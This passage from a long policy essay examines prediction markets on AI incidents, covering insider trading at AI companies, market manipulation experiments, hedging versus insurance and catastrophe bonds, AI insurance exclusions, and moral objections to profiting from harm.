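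It is also unclear which event contracts the rule covers. The CFTC argues that the Maduro contract was a swap because his removal could affect oil prices, Venezuelan bonds and the country's currency. When the charges came out, no court had squarely decided whether all event contracts are swaps, according to Manatt's *The Van Dyke Enforcement Actions*. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that by October prosecutors were calling the contracts "inherently economic" to try to get around two appeals court rulings. The question remained open for the trial, which was due to begin on 7 December (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A contract on an AI disaster that does $100 billion of damage should pass an economic test more easily than one on a president's capture.

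### What AI companies tell their staff

OpenAI has already fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that the executive Fidji Simo told staff the person had used confidential company information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. A spokesperson said OpenAI's policies forbid employees from using such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a product launch or something more serious.

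There may have been many more such trades. Unusual Whales, a company that tracks trading data, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. Ground News reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser. A new account that makes one large bet fits the pattern the CFTC describes in Van Dyke's case, but these are suspicions, and nobody has shown who owned the accounts.

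Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer they charged in May, bet on markets tied to Google searches while holding confidential data about them, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data* (2026). Google suspended him and called the bets a serious breach of its policies. Heise's *Insider Trading* reports that Google also said the material was in principle available to all employees. A company that shares data that widely has many potential insiders to monitor.

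Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted traders with inside information, on the grounds that these traders provide a "signal". OpenAI and Google evidently regard trading on inside information as theft. As far as anyone has said, neither company's case involved a bet on harm.

Bans on insider trading would deprive some AI markets of more information than others. Security researchers, insurers and customers know something about the risk of an AI-run attack on a hospital, and many of them could still trade, though a hospital technician who knows that the backups don't work might have to stay out if he owes his employer a duty of secrecy. But almost everyone who knows how an unreleased model behaves works for its developer or has promised not to talk, so a market on a catastrophe caused by such a model would lose most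 of its best-informed traders.

### A secret about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies had good reason for secrecy, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also named no algorithm, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out.

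Suppose an exchange had listed a contract that year on whether an AI system would find a serious weakness in widely used encryption. The researchers who knew the answer and the officials they told could have bought YES. If enough of them had, the price might have jumped from 2 cents to 40 well before the announcement.

A bank that noticed the jump would have had an earlier reason to switch to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses. That could have been valuable, since Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. But outsiders can't tell how much earlier the warning would have come, because the dates are secret.

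The information would have been more useful to a foreign intelligence service, which would have learned that there was a weakness and that an AI model could find it. It could then have justified spending far more on its own search. If the exchange had listed a separate contract for each major algorithm, the service might also have learned from the prices where to look. The bank wouldn't have needed that detail, since the advice to switch would have been the same.

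The leaker and anyone quick enough to copy the trade would have made the most money, at the expense of the people who sold YES. Everyone who relies on the affected encryption would have faced more risk. The CFTC sees it as an advantage of event contracts that their prices may quickly reflect new information, but with a secret like this one, that speed would have been dangerous.

Secrecy had drawbacks too. The Rupture Brief objects that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Official warnings also conflicted. On 2 December three federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, described "a significant threat" in a separate notice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that this confusion rattled markets. The contract on a discovery wouldn't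 have resolved it, because the discovery was already known and the open question was how soon anyone could exploit it. A contract on a theft that uses the weakness would have addressed that question and leaked less information, since a researcher who finds a flaw doesn't know whether a criminal will find it too.

Insiders who knew whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin could have made money by trading it, without any event contract. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, and the companies didn't say whether it was affected. On the day of the announcement, bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. An observer couldn't have told whether relief, rumor or inside knowledge moved the price. The price of an event contract is tied to a specific event, so it can warn the public more clearly,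 but it can also reveal more of what insiders know.

### Trades meant to mislead

In the earlier example of price manipulation, an AI company facing a vote on a safety bill buys NO in the catastrophe contract until YES falls from 8 cents to 2. With *b* at $10,000, this costs $13,863. The company makes a profit of $632 if there is no catastrophe and loses the whole stake if there is one. Assuming that 8% was the right figure, it loses $528 on average, although it has a 92% chance of making a profit.

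Another trader could push the price back to 8 cents by spending $632 on YES. On average that trader would gain the $528 that the company loses, but would have a 92% chance of losing the whole $632. The company could also buy again, and repeating the trade every day for a month would tie up about $416,000 and cost about $16,000 on average, which is little for a large company to spend on lobbying.

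Hanson and his fellow economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate, because the money he is expected to lose attracts better-informed traders. This works if those traders can win enough to pay for their research, but an average gain of $528 is too small.

An attacker who wants to look harmless has to pay more. Suppose rumors have lifted the price of the hospital contract to 10 cents, and a gang buys NO until YES falls to 2 cents, hoping that the hospitals will relax. This costs $16,094, which the gang loses if its attack succeeds. It also gives up the $23,000 it could have made by buying YES instead. A gang that only wanted to win a bet would never do this, but one that expects $300,000 in ransom from a successful attack would still gain if the lower price made success six percentage points more likely.

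False alarms are cheaper. If the exchange lists a separate contract for each hospital group, the gang can spend $953 to raise the price of YES from 1 cent to 10 cents for a group it doesn't plan to attack. Bailey's terrorists used the same trick when they bid up the price of a contract on Mubarak's death.

Rule 180.1 covers some manipulation of this kind. The CFTC used it against George Santos over his State of the Union bets, its first manipulation case on a prediction market, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*. Santos posted misleading messages. A company that quietly buys NO would be harder to catch, because it doesn't need to post any and can claim that it trusts its product.

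### Can planted trades move the price for long?

Early experiments were reassuring about price manipulation. In a laboratory market that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, some traders had a financial incentive to distort the price. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were no less accurate. But as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, traders in such laboratory markets are usually students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn. They also describe a 1998 study in which the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

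Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, using 817 markets on subjects such as elections, wars and AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought YES in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought NO in the second until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

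| Time after the trades | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Share of the effect undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The last row includes some markets that had already settled, where a planted trade could no longer have any effect. In the markets still open, traders had undone 41%.

The distortion was also cheap. The researchers shifted each price for two months for at most Ṁ200, worth $2 at the time, and skipped any market that would have cost more to move.

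Play money doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Traders appeared to correct these prices faster, but the average price was still higher in the YES group than in the NO group on each of the six days with complete data.

Markets with more traders recovered better. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the effect in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus the figure was 47%, compared with 23% for the others, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the lasting effect to traders partly treating the price itself as evidence. Someone who sees a price fall from 40% to 35% may suppose that somebody knows something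 and lower her own estimate, but a separate forecast gives her a reason not to.

These results apply fairly directly to the existing play-money questions on AI harm. Markets in the main experiment had an average of 27 traders when the researchers made their trade, and Manifold's question on loss of control had 26. The results are a weaker guide to large real-money markets. Moving a price there costs far more, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a shift of the same size would last longer, because it would cost more to undo and other traders would take such an expensive bet more seriously. Nobody has tested this prediction. The experiment also included few markets with prices near zero, where most disaster contracts would trade. Adding five points to a 1-cent price would make the risk look six times as large, which traders might find harder to believe.

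If traders do learn from one another's bets, letting employees of AI companies trade makes a planted trade more convincing. A company's lobbyists could buy a large amount of NO, and outsiders might think the buyer was an engineer who knows that the product is safe. A ban on employee trading would make the purchase easier to dismiss, but it would also stop an engineer who knows that the product is dangerous from pushing the price back.

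## Hedging, insurance and betting on other people's losses

Planted trades make an event contract's price less informative, but a firm that buys YES to cover its own losses mainly needs the payout. Supporters cite this use, called hedging, as the second benefit of markets on AI incidents, and US law also gives it some weight.

### Covering a $5 million outage

Suppose a hospital group runs its appointments and test results on one company's AI model, and a long outage would cost the group $5 million. An exchange lists a contract that pays $1 per YES share if the company's service is down for at least 24 hours in a row during 2027. The true chance is 2%, and a YES share costs 3 cents. The group buys 5 million shares for $150,000. The shares return $100,000 on average, so the protection has an expected cost of $50,000. That may be a good deal if an uncovered loss would force the group to close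 a ward.

But the contract pays for the company's outage and not for the group's loss, and one can happen without the other.

| What happens in 2027 | Group's loss | Payout | Result, including the cost of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is down for 30 hours and the hospitals' systems stop | $5 million | $5 million | −$150,000 |
| The service is down for 20 hours, but the hospitals need days to recover | $5 million | $0 | −$5.15 million |
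| The service is down for 30 hours, but the hospitals' backup works | $0 | $5 million | +$4.85 million |
| No outage | $0 | $0 | −$150,000 |

Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of losing $5 million, the contract has a 2% chance of paying, and the chance that both happen is 1.2%. The group then gets nothing in two out of five cases where it needs the money. To keep its finances as steady as possible, it should buy only about 3 million shares, and even that reduces their standard deviation by just 19%.

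The group would also struggle to buy 5 million shares at 3 cents each. In the shallow market of the earlier examples, with *b* at $10,000, the shares would cost $4.96 million, which makes the hedge pointless. *b* would have to be about $17 million for the group's purchase to raise the price only from 3 cents to 4. On an exchange without an automated market maker, other traders would have to lock up $4.85 million to earn the group's $150,000. If they could earn 4% in a savings account and the exchange paid no interest, they shouldn't sell for less than about 5.8 cents a share. At that price, the group would pay roughly $290,000 for cover worth $100,000 on average.

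An insurer can offer the same cover while holding much less money. If it insures 100 such groups for $5 million each, and their losses are unrelated, it expects two claims a year. Reserves of $30 million would pay every claim in 99.6% of years, while an exchange would have to hold the full $500 million.

However, the insurer loses this advantage if one outage hits all 100 groups together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies' models account for over 80% of AI deployments. In a factory example from Lyons (2026), *Arising Out of AI?*, one badly calibrated AI camera can approve a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims at once.

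### Why Britain required an insurable interest

Anyone could buy the same YES shares as the hospital group, including people who would lose nothing in an outage. Insurance law normally prevents this by requiring the buyer to have an insurable interest, meaning that they would suffer a loss if the insured event happened.

In eighteenth-century Britain, buyers often had no such interest. Londoners took out policies on the lives of strangers, including sick politicians and George II when he went to war in 1743. In 1765 speculators bet on how many of about 800 destitute German migrants outside London would die within a week. People also insured ships and cargoes that they didn't own. Parliament complained in the preamble to the Marine Insurance Act 1745 that this had led to the fraudulent loss and destruction of many ships.

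Parliament extended the requirement to lives and other events in the Life Assurance Act 1774, on the grounds that insurance without an interest had "introduced a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act made a policy void if the person who would benefit had no interest in the life or event. The policy also had to name that person, and the payout couldn't exceed the value of the interest. Under rules like these, the hospital group could buy up to $5 million of cover against the outage, but an outsider could buy none.

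The preamble to the 1774 Act is about gambling and doesn't mention murder, but the rule also removes a stranger's reward for killing the person insured. People with an insurable interest can still be tempted, and some have murdered their husbands or wives for the insurance money.

Companies began selling rain insurance in the United States in 1919 to the organizers of events such as baseball games and county fairs (Pietruska, in *Catastrophe markets*). At first, buyers didn't have to show an insurable interest, so some people insured other people's businesses and hoped for rain.

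Pietruska also imagines a homeowner without enough insurance who bets that a wildfire won't be contained, to recover part of what the fire destroyed. This bet is a hedge, and few people would object to it. But traders on prediction markets don't have to disclose what they stand to lose, so an arsonist could buy the same shares.

### Swaps on other people's debts

Credit default swaps already form a large market in which buyers don't need an insurable interest. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss on a stated amount of debt if the borrower defaults. For a bank that lent a company $10 million, buying $10 million of swaps works like insurance. A hedge fund that lent nothing can buy the same swaps to bet that the company will default, which traders call a naked position.

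Defenders of naked swaps say that the extra trading makes swaps easier to buy and sell, and that prices reveal trouble sooner. People make the same arguments for open markets on AI incidents. Critics answer that the buyers profit from a borrower's collapse and may help cause it. The European Union has banned naked swaps on its members' government debt since November 2012.

A buyer that owns the debt can still gain from a default if it buys too much cover. A lender that holds $10 million of a company's debt and $15 million of swaps makes money if the company defaults, so it has a reason to refuse the company more time to pay. The 1774 Act's limit on the payout prevents this kind of over-insurance.

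In 2018 the investment firm GSO tried to arrange a default by the US homebuilder Hovnanian. GSO had bought swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted, and it offered the company cheap financing to skip an interest payment of about $1 million. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, which it owed to its own subsidiary. The CFTC warned that engineered defaults might count as market manipulation. GSO then settled with a firm that had sold swaps, and Hovnanian made the payment. Similarly, if a contract paid out when an AI company's service was down for 24 hours, someone holding the contract could pay the company to prolong an outage.

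Event contracts avoid one danger of swaps, which is that the seller may be unable to pay. The insurer AIG sold swaps without setting aside enough money to honor them, and the US government had to rescue it in 2008. A prediction market that holds the full $1 for each pair of shares can pay every winner.

### Cover that makes its owner careless

A hedge can also create moral hazard in the strict sense. Suppose an AI developer would lose $50 million in lawsuits and sales if its product caused a fatal accident. For $1 million it could run extra tests that cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%. The tests would save it $1.5 million on average, so they are worth the money. But if the developer already owns 30 million YES shares in a contract on the accident, it would lose only $20 million. The tests would then save it $600,000 on average, which is less than they cost, so it has a financial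 reason to skip them even though the hedge does nothing to protect the people who could die.

If it owns more than 50 million shares, the developer would profit from the accident, and carelessness becomes hard to tell apart from outcome manipulation. (A developer that bought NO would have more reason to be careful.)

Insurers face moral hazard too, but they can limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's operations and charging careless customers more. The Institute for Law & AI cites safety training and driving monitors in car insurance, and notes that insurers also pay for safety research, such as work on better headlights. For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test a customer's system and pay people to try to break it. A trader who holds NO in the accident contract can't take such measures, because he doesn't know who bought the YES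 shares and has no right to inspect anyone's software.

The hospital group's outage contract is better in this respect. The group can't affect whether the AI company's service fails, and it gets the same payout whether or not its own backup works. Suppose the group has a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million, and a backup that would prevent the whole loss costs $50,000 a year. The backup saves $100,000 a year on average, and the group keeps that saving if it has hedged with YES shares. With full insurance, the saving goes to the insurer unless the insurer lowers the premium. Basis risk makes the contract a less reliable hedge, but it also leaves the group with a good reason to protect itself.

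### Who insured AI losses in 2026

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper, reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but warns that this could change quickly if AI exclusions became common.

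In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms most US general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

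Those records don't show how many customers have lost cover. In July, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes said insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). General liability insurance pays mainly for harm to other people, so the exclusions could leave the hospital group uncovered if an injured patient sues. The group's own $5 million outage loss would normally fall under a cyber or business interruption policy.

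The words "arising out of" again require someone to decide what an AI caused. In the earlier hospital attack example, an insurer could refuse a claim because an AI agent found the way in, and the hospital could reply that the loss arose from an unpatched server. After a self-driving crash, a court might instead have to decide whether steering a car is a response, because Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses".

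Other insurers have begun to offer explicit cover. The British insurer CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar move by its rival Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November the US company Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their policies while American ones focus on excluding it. As of August, no product in the state-approved US market replaced the cover that the exclusions remove, according to Rosanes (2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

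AIG, which filed to exclude AI from its liability policies, also launched a cloud outage policy that resembles the hospital group's hedge (Willard 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). The policy is parametric, which means that it pays when a measurement passes a set level, and the customer doesn't have to prove the size of a loss. A parametric policy on an AI outage would have much the same basis risk as YES shares, but an insurer could sell it only to firms that depend on the service.

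### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can pass very large losses on to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets and pays them interest plus an extra annual return called a spread. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back when the bond ends. This puts the investors in the position of NO holders and the insurer in that of a YES holder.

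Nobody appears to have issued a bond specifically for AI, but several cover cyber losses. The largest that Beazley has completed, PoleStar Re 2026-1, raised $300 million in December 2025 and lasts until the end of 2028. Its trigger is Beazley's own losses from a single cyber event, so there is little basis risk. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* lists three classes of notes.

| Class | Size | Investors start to lose money when Beazley's losses reach | Modeled average loss per year | Spread per year |
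|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion | 0.82% | 7% |
| B | $100 million | $600 million | 1.31% | 9% |
| C | $60 million | $500 million | 2.05% | 10.5% |

Beazley has $670 million of outstanding cover from cyber catastrophe bonds, according to the Royal Gazette. In November 2026 the insurer sought at least $200 million more from investors, according to Evans (2026), in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*.

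Cumulus Re is smaller but closer to an event contract. It gives the reinsurer Hannover Re a year of cover, worth $35 million, against long outages of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud service in certain regions, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). All three had significant outages in the second half of 2025, but none triggered the bond. The trigger is the length of the outage, so an outage caused by an AI agent would presumably count without anyone having to prove the agent's role.

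Investors have also accepted the risk of deliberate harm. In 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of cover from the first catastrophe bond to include US terrorism (Evans, 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US*). A terrorist who bought a share of such a bond would lose money by carrying out an attack. The payout would go only to AXA XL, which would already be paying claims.

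AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue their own bonds and pay investors a higher return if independent auditors rate their safety practices poorly. It assumes that investors would lose 2% a year on average and demand a return of 10–14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 0.5% of the $100 billion of damage in the catastrophe contract described earlier.

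Choosing a trigger for payment would be difficult. A court's award of damages is an accurate trigger, but victims and investors might wait years for it. A technical measurement, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might miss the real disaster. Payment could also depend on AI losses across the industry exceeding a threshold, but then a careful developer would share the cost of a careless one's failures.

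### When the state pays

Private investors won't cover the largest catastrophes in full. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover for AI agents with limits in the billions by 2030, but that society-wide losses will need other arrangements. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backing. They cite the collapse of terrorism insurance after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but the 2001 collapse supports their concern.

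An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024), argued that governments already insure such disasters without charging for it, because they can't credibly promise to abandon the victims or let a vital industry fail. This free cover is another source of moral hazard. Trout proposes compulsory government cover, with a fee for each large training run that rises with the estimated risk. The US scheme for nuclear power, by contrast, based its fees on a plant's maximum output, so an operator paid the same however carefully it ran the plant.

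To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and developers, and reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of respondents put the chance of a disaster above 5%, but the average prediction was that only 15% would, that answer earns a reward. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. The payment doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens, so nobody can earn it by causing one. But the answers could all be wrong, and developers would want low estimates. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

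### How much of the case for hedging survives

Insurance is the better tool for ordinary losses. It pays for the loss the customer actually suffers, needs less capital when losses are unrelated, and lets the insurer check that the customer is taking care. The best case for event contracts is that they could provide cover that insurers won't sell, and insurers were withdrawing some cover in 2026. But they withdrew it because it meant risking millions of dollars on an event with almost no history. Somebody on an exchange would have to take the same risk, and traders who know less than the insurers are unlikely to do it cheaply.

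Some investors will take such risks, as the cyber bonds show, but they can do it without paying strangers when a disaster happens. The hospital group needs people to sell it YES shares, and speculators who also want to buy them push up the price it pays. Those speculators also help the group a little, because professional traders are more willing to sell shares they can easily buy back. According to Pietruska, most trading in weather derivatives, which energy companies created as a hedge, is speculation.

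An exchange could therefore serve hedgers by letting anyone buy NO but letting only people with an insurable interest buy YES, up to the amount they could lose. Small firms that no insurer will cover might find this useful. But the price would be less informative. A security researcher who discovers that an AI product is dangerous could no longer buy YES, and could raise the price only by persuading others to stop selling. Hedging alone gives little reason to allow bets on other people's losses, so the case for an open market depends on the information in its prices.

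### Premiums as a public price of risk

Insurance might also supply some of that information. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that a strong AI insurance market could help both the parties to a policy and outsiders understand the risks of AI development. But a large company usually negotiates its premium in private, and the premium depends on how much of each loss the company agrees to bear. A hospital's premium might rise because the hospital adopted a new AI system or because its insurer had a bad year.

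Bond spreads are easier to find, but they exaggerate the risk even more than many YES prices do. The spreads on the three PoleStar classes are between five and nine times the modeled average loss. Investors want extra pay for the chance of a large loss and for the possibility that the model is wrong. The extra pay isn't for waiting, since they earn interest on their money in the meantime. The modeled losses are more informative than the prices, and they come from a risk-modeling firm, not from trading.

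AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought AI bonds at plausible prices, this would signal that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. The lack of buyers could equally mean that investors can't estimate the risk, or that they already own too many technology shares, which would probably fall in the same disaster.

The public would learn more from insurance claims. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of AI incidents, and want insurers to report how many AI policies they have sold, what they charged and how much they paid out. Published totals would show whether AI failures were becoming more expensive, without offering anyone a payout if another failure occurred. But the totals would come out months after the losses, and people could learn little from them about a catastrophe that has never happened.

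## The moral objection to profiting from harm

Many people would think it wrong to make money when strangers die, even if nobody could cause an AI incident to win a bet or move a price to mislead anyone. In The New Bazaar's interview *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), the economist Alvin Roth, who has studied such objections, defines a repugnant transaction as one that some people want to make and others think they shouldn't, even though it is hard to say how it harms the objectors.

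The philosopher Michael Sandel describes two people who look out of a window, see a stranger walking unsteadily, and bet on how long he will live. Solman's first response, in *Betting on Death* (2012), is "It's creepy." The stranger never hears about the bet, and it doesn't shorten his life. If the bet is still wrong, there are at least three possible reasons: one of the bettors now has a reason to want him to die soon, both are treating his life as a game, and somebody should go out and help him if he looks that ill.

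### Wanting people to die

In *The Moral Economy of Speculation* (2013), Sandel describes a market that gave investors a reason to hope for early deaths. In the 1980s and 1990s, people with AIDS sold their life insurance policies to raise money for their last months. An investor might pay $50,000 for a $100,000 policy, take over the premiums, and collect when the seller died. The investor doubled his money if the seller died within a year, but the yearly return was half as large if the seller lived for two. New HIV drugs therefore hurt investors, and one executive complained that longer survival "does play havoc with your returns".

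Sandel admits that a dying man may have no reason to care what a distant investor hopes. He suggests the damage is to the investor's character, and to the moral sense of a society where such bets are common. Barba (2026), in *When the Future Becomes a Trade*, worries similarly about contracts on wars and epidemics. She thinks they cultivate detachment and make disasters easier to watch, though she doesn't think they cause disasters.

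There is good evidence that people blame bettors for wanting the harm to happen. *Benefiting from Misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) reports four online experiments about investors who couldn't affect the events they bet on. In one, 116 Americans read about a fund manager who bought bonds whose value depended on whether a hurricane hit a poor country. Some read that he was simply betting, and others that the bonds offset his firm's losses, so that the firm would do equally well whether or not the hurricane hit. Participants rated him on scales from 1 to 9.

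| The manager's bonds | How much he seems to want a hurricane | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if a hurricane strikes, as a bet | 7.35 | 4.78 |
| Pay if a hurricane strikes, to offset losses | 2.72 | 2.26 |
| Pay if no hurricane strikes, as a bet | 1.20 | 2.76 |
| Pay if no hurricane strikes, to offset losses | 2.92 | 2.45 |

Only the bet on a hurricane drew significantly more blame than the others, and even that rating was near the middle of the scale. In another experiment, participants blamed a man who bet against a company's shares about equally whether the shares fell and he made money or rose and he lost it.

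The participants may have been wrong about what such bettors want. Boyd (2026), in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, points out that someone can bet on more hurricanes because he thinks they are coming, without wanting any. Pietruska quotes a Polymarket user who had bet on the Los Angeles wildfires and wrote, "I hope I do lose." Many people stand to inherit a house and still hope their parents live for decades. A financial interest in a death makes it more tempting to wish for that death, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. The experiments measured what observers assume about bettors, not how betting affects bettors, so Sandel's claim about character remains a plausible guess.

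The objection also shouldn't apply to every bet that could pay out because of harm. The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul* argues that anyone who bets on US elections is also betting on harms such as children catching a once-eradicated illness. By that standard, almost any bet on public life would be a bet on somebody's suffering. Boyd sensibly separates direct consequences from indirect ones. Mass death is a direct consequence of nuclear war. A low valuation for an AI company could follow a fatal accident, but it could also follow a weak quarter, so a trader who bets on it needn't want anyone to get hurt.

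### Treating the victims as a game

Some people also dislike bets that a disaster won't happen. A hope for harm can't explain this, because someone who buys NO in a contract on nuclear war wants to avoid war, as nearly everyone does. Boyd explains the unease with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should use other people merely as a means. On this view, both sides of the trade fail to respect the possible victims, because both treat the victims' lives as a way to make money.

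By this reasoning, a bet on a basketball game seems wrong too, since the bettor also uses the players to make money. Boyd replies that a bet on death shows a callousness that a bet on sport doesn't. But the hurricane experiment gives his view little support. Participants put no more blame on the manager who bet against a hurricane than on the one who was only protecting his firm, so most people don't seem to mind buying NO much, even if it is disrespectful.

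Sandel is more concerned with the attitude that a bet on death expresses, which he calls dehumanizing. Philosophers call this type of argument a semiotic objection. It holds that a market can be wrong because of what people express by taking part, even if the market exploits nobody and harms no third party (Jonker, 2019, *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"*).

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject all such objections in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015). They argue that the meaning of a market is a convention, like the meaning of the word "cat", and that people should change conventions that do harm. If an infant died every time somebody said "I respect you as an end in yourself", everyone should stop saying it. Likewise, they say, if a market saves lives but a culture considers it insulting, the culture should change what it considers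 insulting.

That is a strong reply to anyone who objects only that it is vulgar to put a price next to the word "death". It is a weaker reply to the charge of callousness, because callousness doesn't depend on a convention. While Los Angeles burned, another user in Pietruska's account wrote, "Wow, I could do markets like this all day." The remark shows indifference to the people losing their homes, whatever his culture thinks about money. Brennan and Jaworski also limit their argument to markets that raise no other serious objection, such as harm to others, so it doesn't cover a contract that could tempt someone to attack a hospital.

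Governments have sometimes banned a practice to protect dignity even when the person most affected wanted it. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, describes a French performer with dwarfism who earned his living by letting people throw him. The performer challenged the bans on dwarf tossing, saying that dignity consists in having a job, but the United Nations Human Rights Committee sided with France. The comparison is loose because bettors don't touch anyone, but unlike the performer, people who die in an AI accident never agreed to be the subject of a bet.

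### Knowing about a danger and trading on it

If people at a window are betting on whether a stranger will die, and one of them recognizes the signs of a stroke, he should call an ambulance. Betting on the stranger's death would be ugly, but failing to get him help is worse, and would be just as wrong if nobody had bet. Senator Wyden made this objection in 2003 when he said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI.

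The safety researcher in the section on insiders faced the same choice, and she stood to make the most money by keeping quiet about the flaw she had found. Three people in her position might act differently. Carla reports the flaw and buys YES after her employer ignores her. Dana buys YES without telling anyone about the flaw, and Eve also tells nobody but doesn't bet.

Dana and Eve both left strangers in danger by staying silent. Dana's conduct is worse because she profits from her silence, but not having bet wouldn't excuse Eve if someone died. Carla placed a bet too, but she also tried to prevent the harm by giving a warning. She may still owe the public more, such as a call to a regulator, and her contract may forbid the trade.

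A useful warning has to include which product has the flaw and how to fix it, and it has to reach somebody who can act on those details. A defender of markets could say that Dana does warn people, because her purchase raises the price, but nobody can learn either detail from a higher price.

The duty also applies to only some traders. It is strongest for a person who knows something specific, can tell someone able to prevent the harm, and would lose little by doing so. An insurer who has noticed a modest rise in claims doesn't know of any particular attack, and an outsider who thinks AI companies are careless has nothing to report. So the duty supports requiring people to report a danger before they trade on it, but it doesn't show that the contract itself is wrong.

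### Life insurance was once a scandal

Many Americans once condemned life insurance in similar terms. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* quotes a typical critic of the early nineteenth century, who asked whether it was "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction". The sociologist Viviana Zelizer writes in *Human Values and the Market* that many people rejected it because they felt it turned the sacred event of death into a vulgar commodity. Most of that resistance had faded by the late nineteenth century.

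Brennan and Jaworski conclude that revulsion can do great harm. A culture that sees life insurance as a wish to profit from death leaves widows and orphans to depend on charity. Future generations might find today's horror at disaster contracts as hard to understand as we find that view of life insurance.

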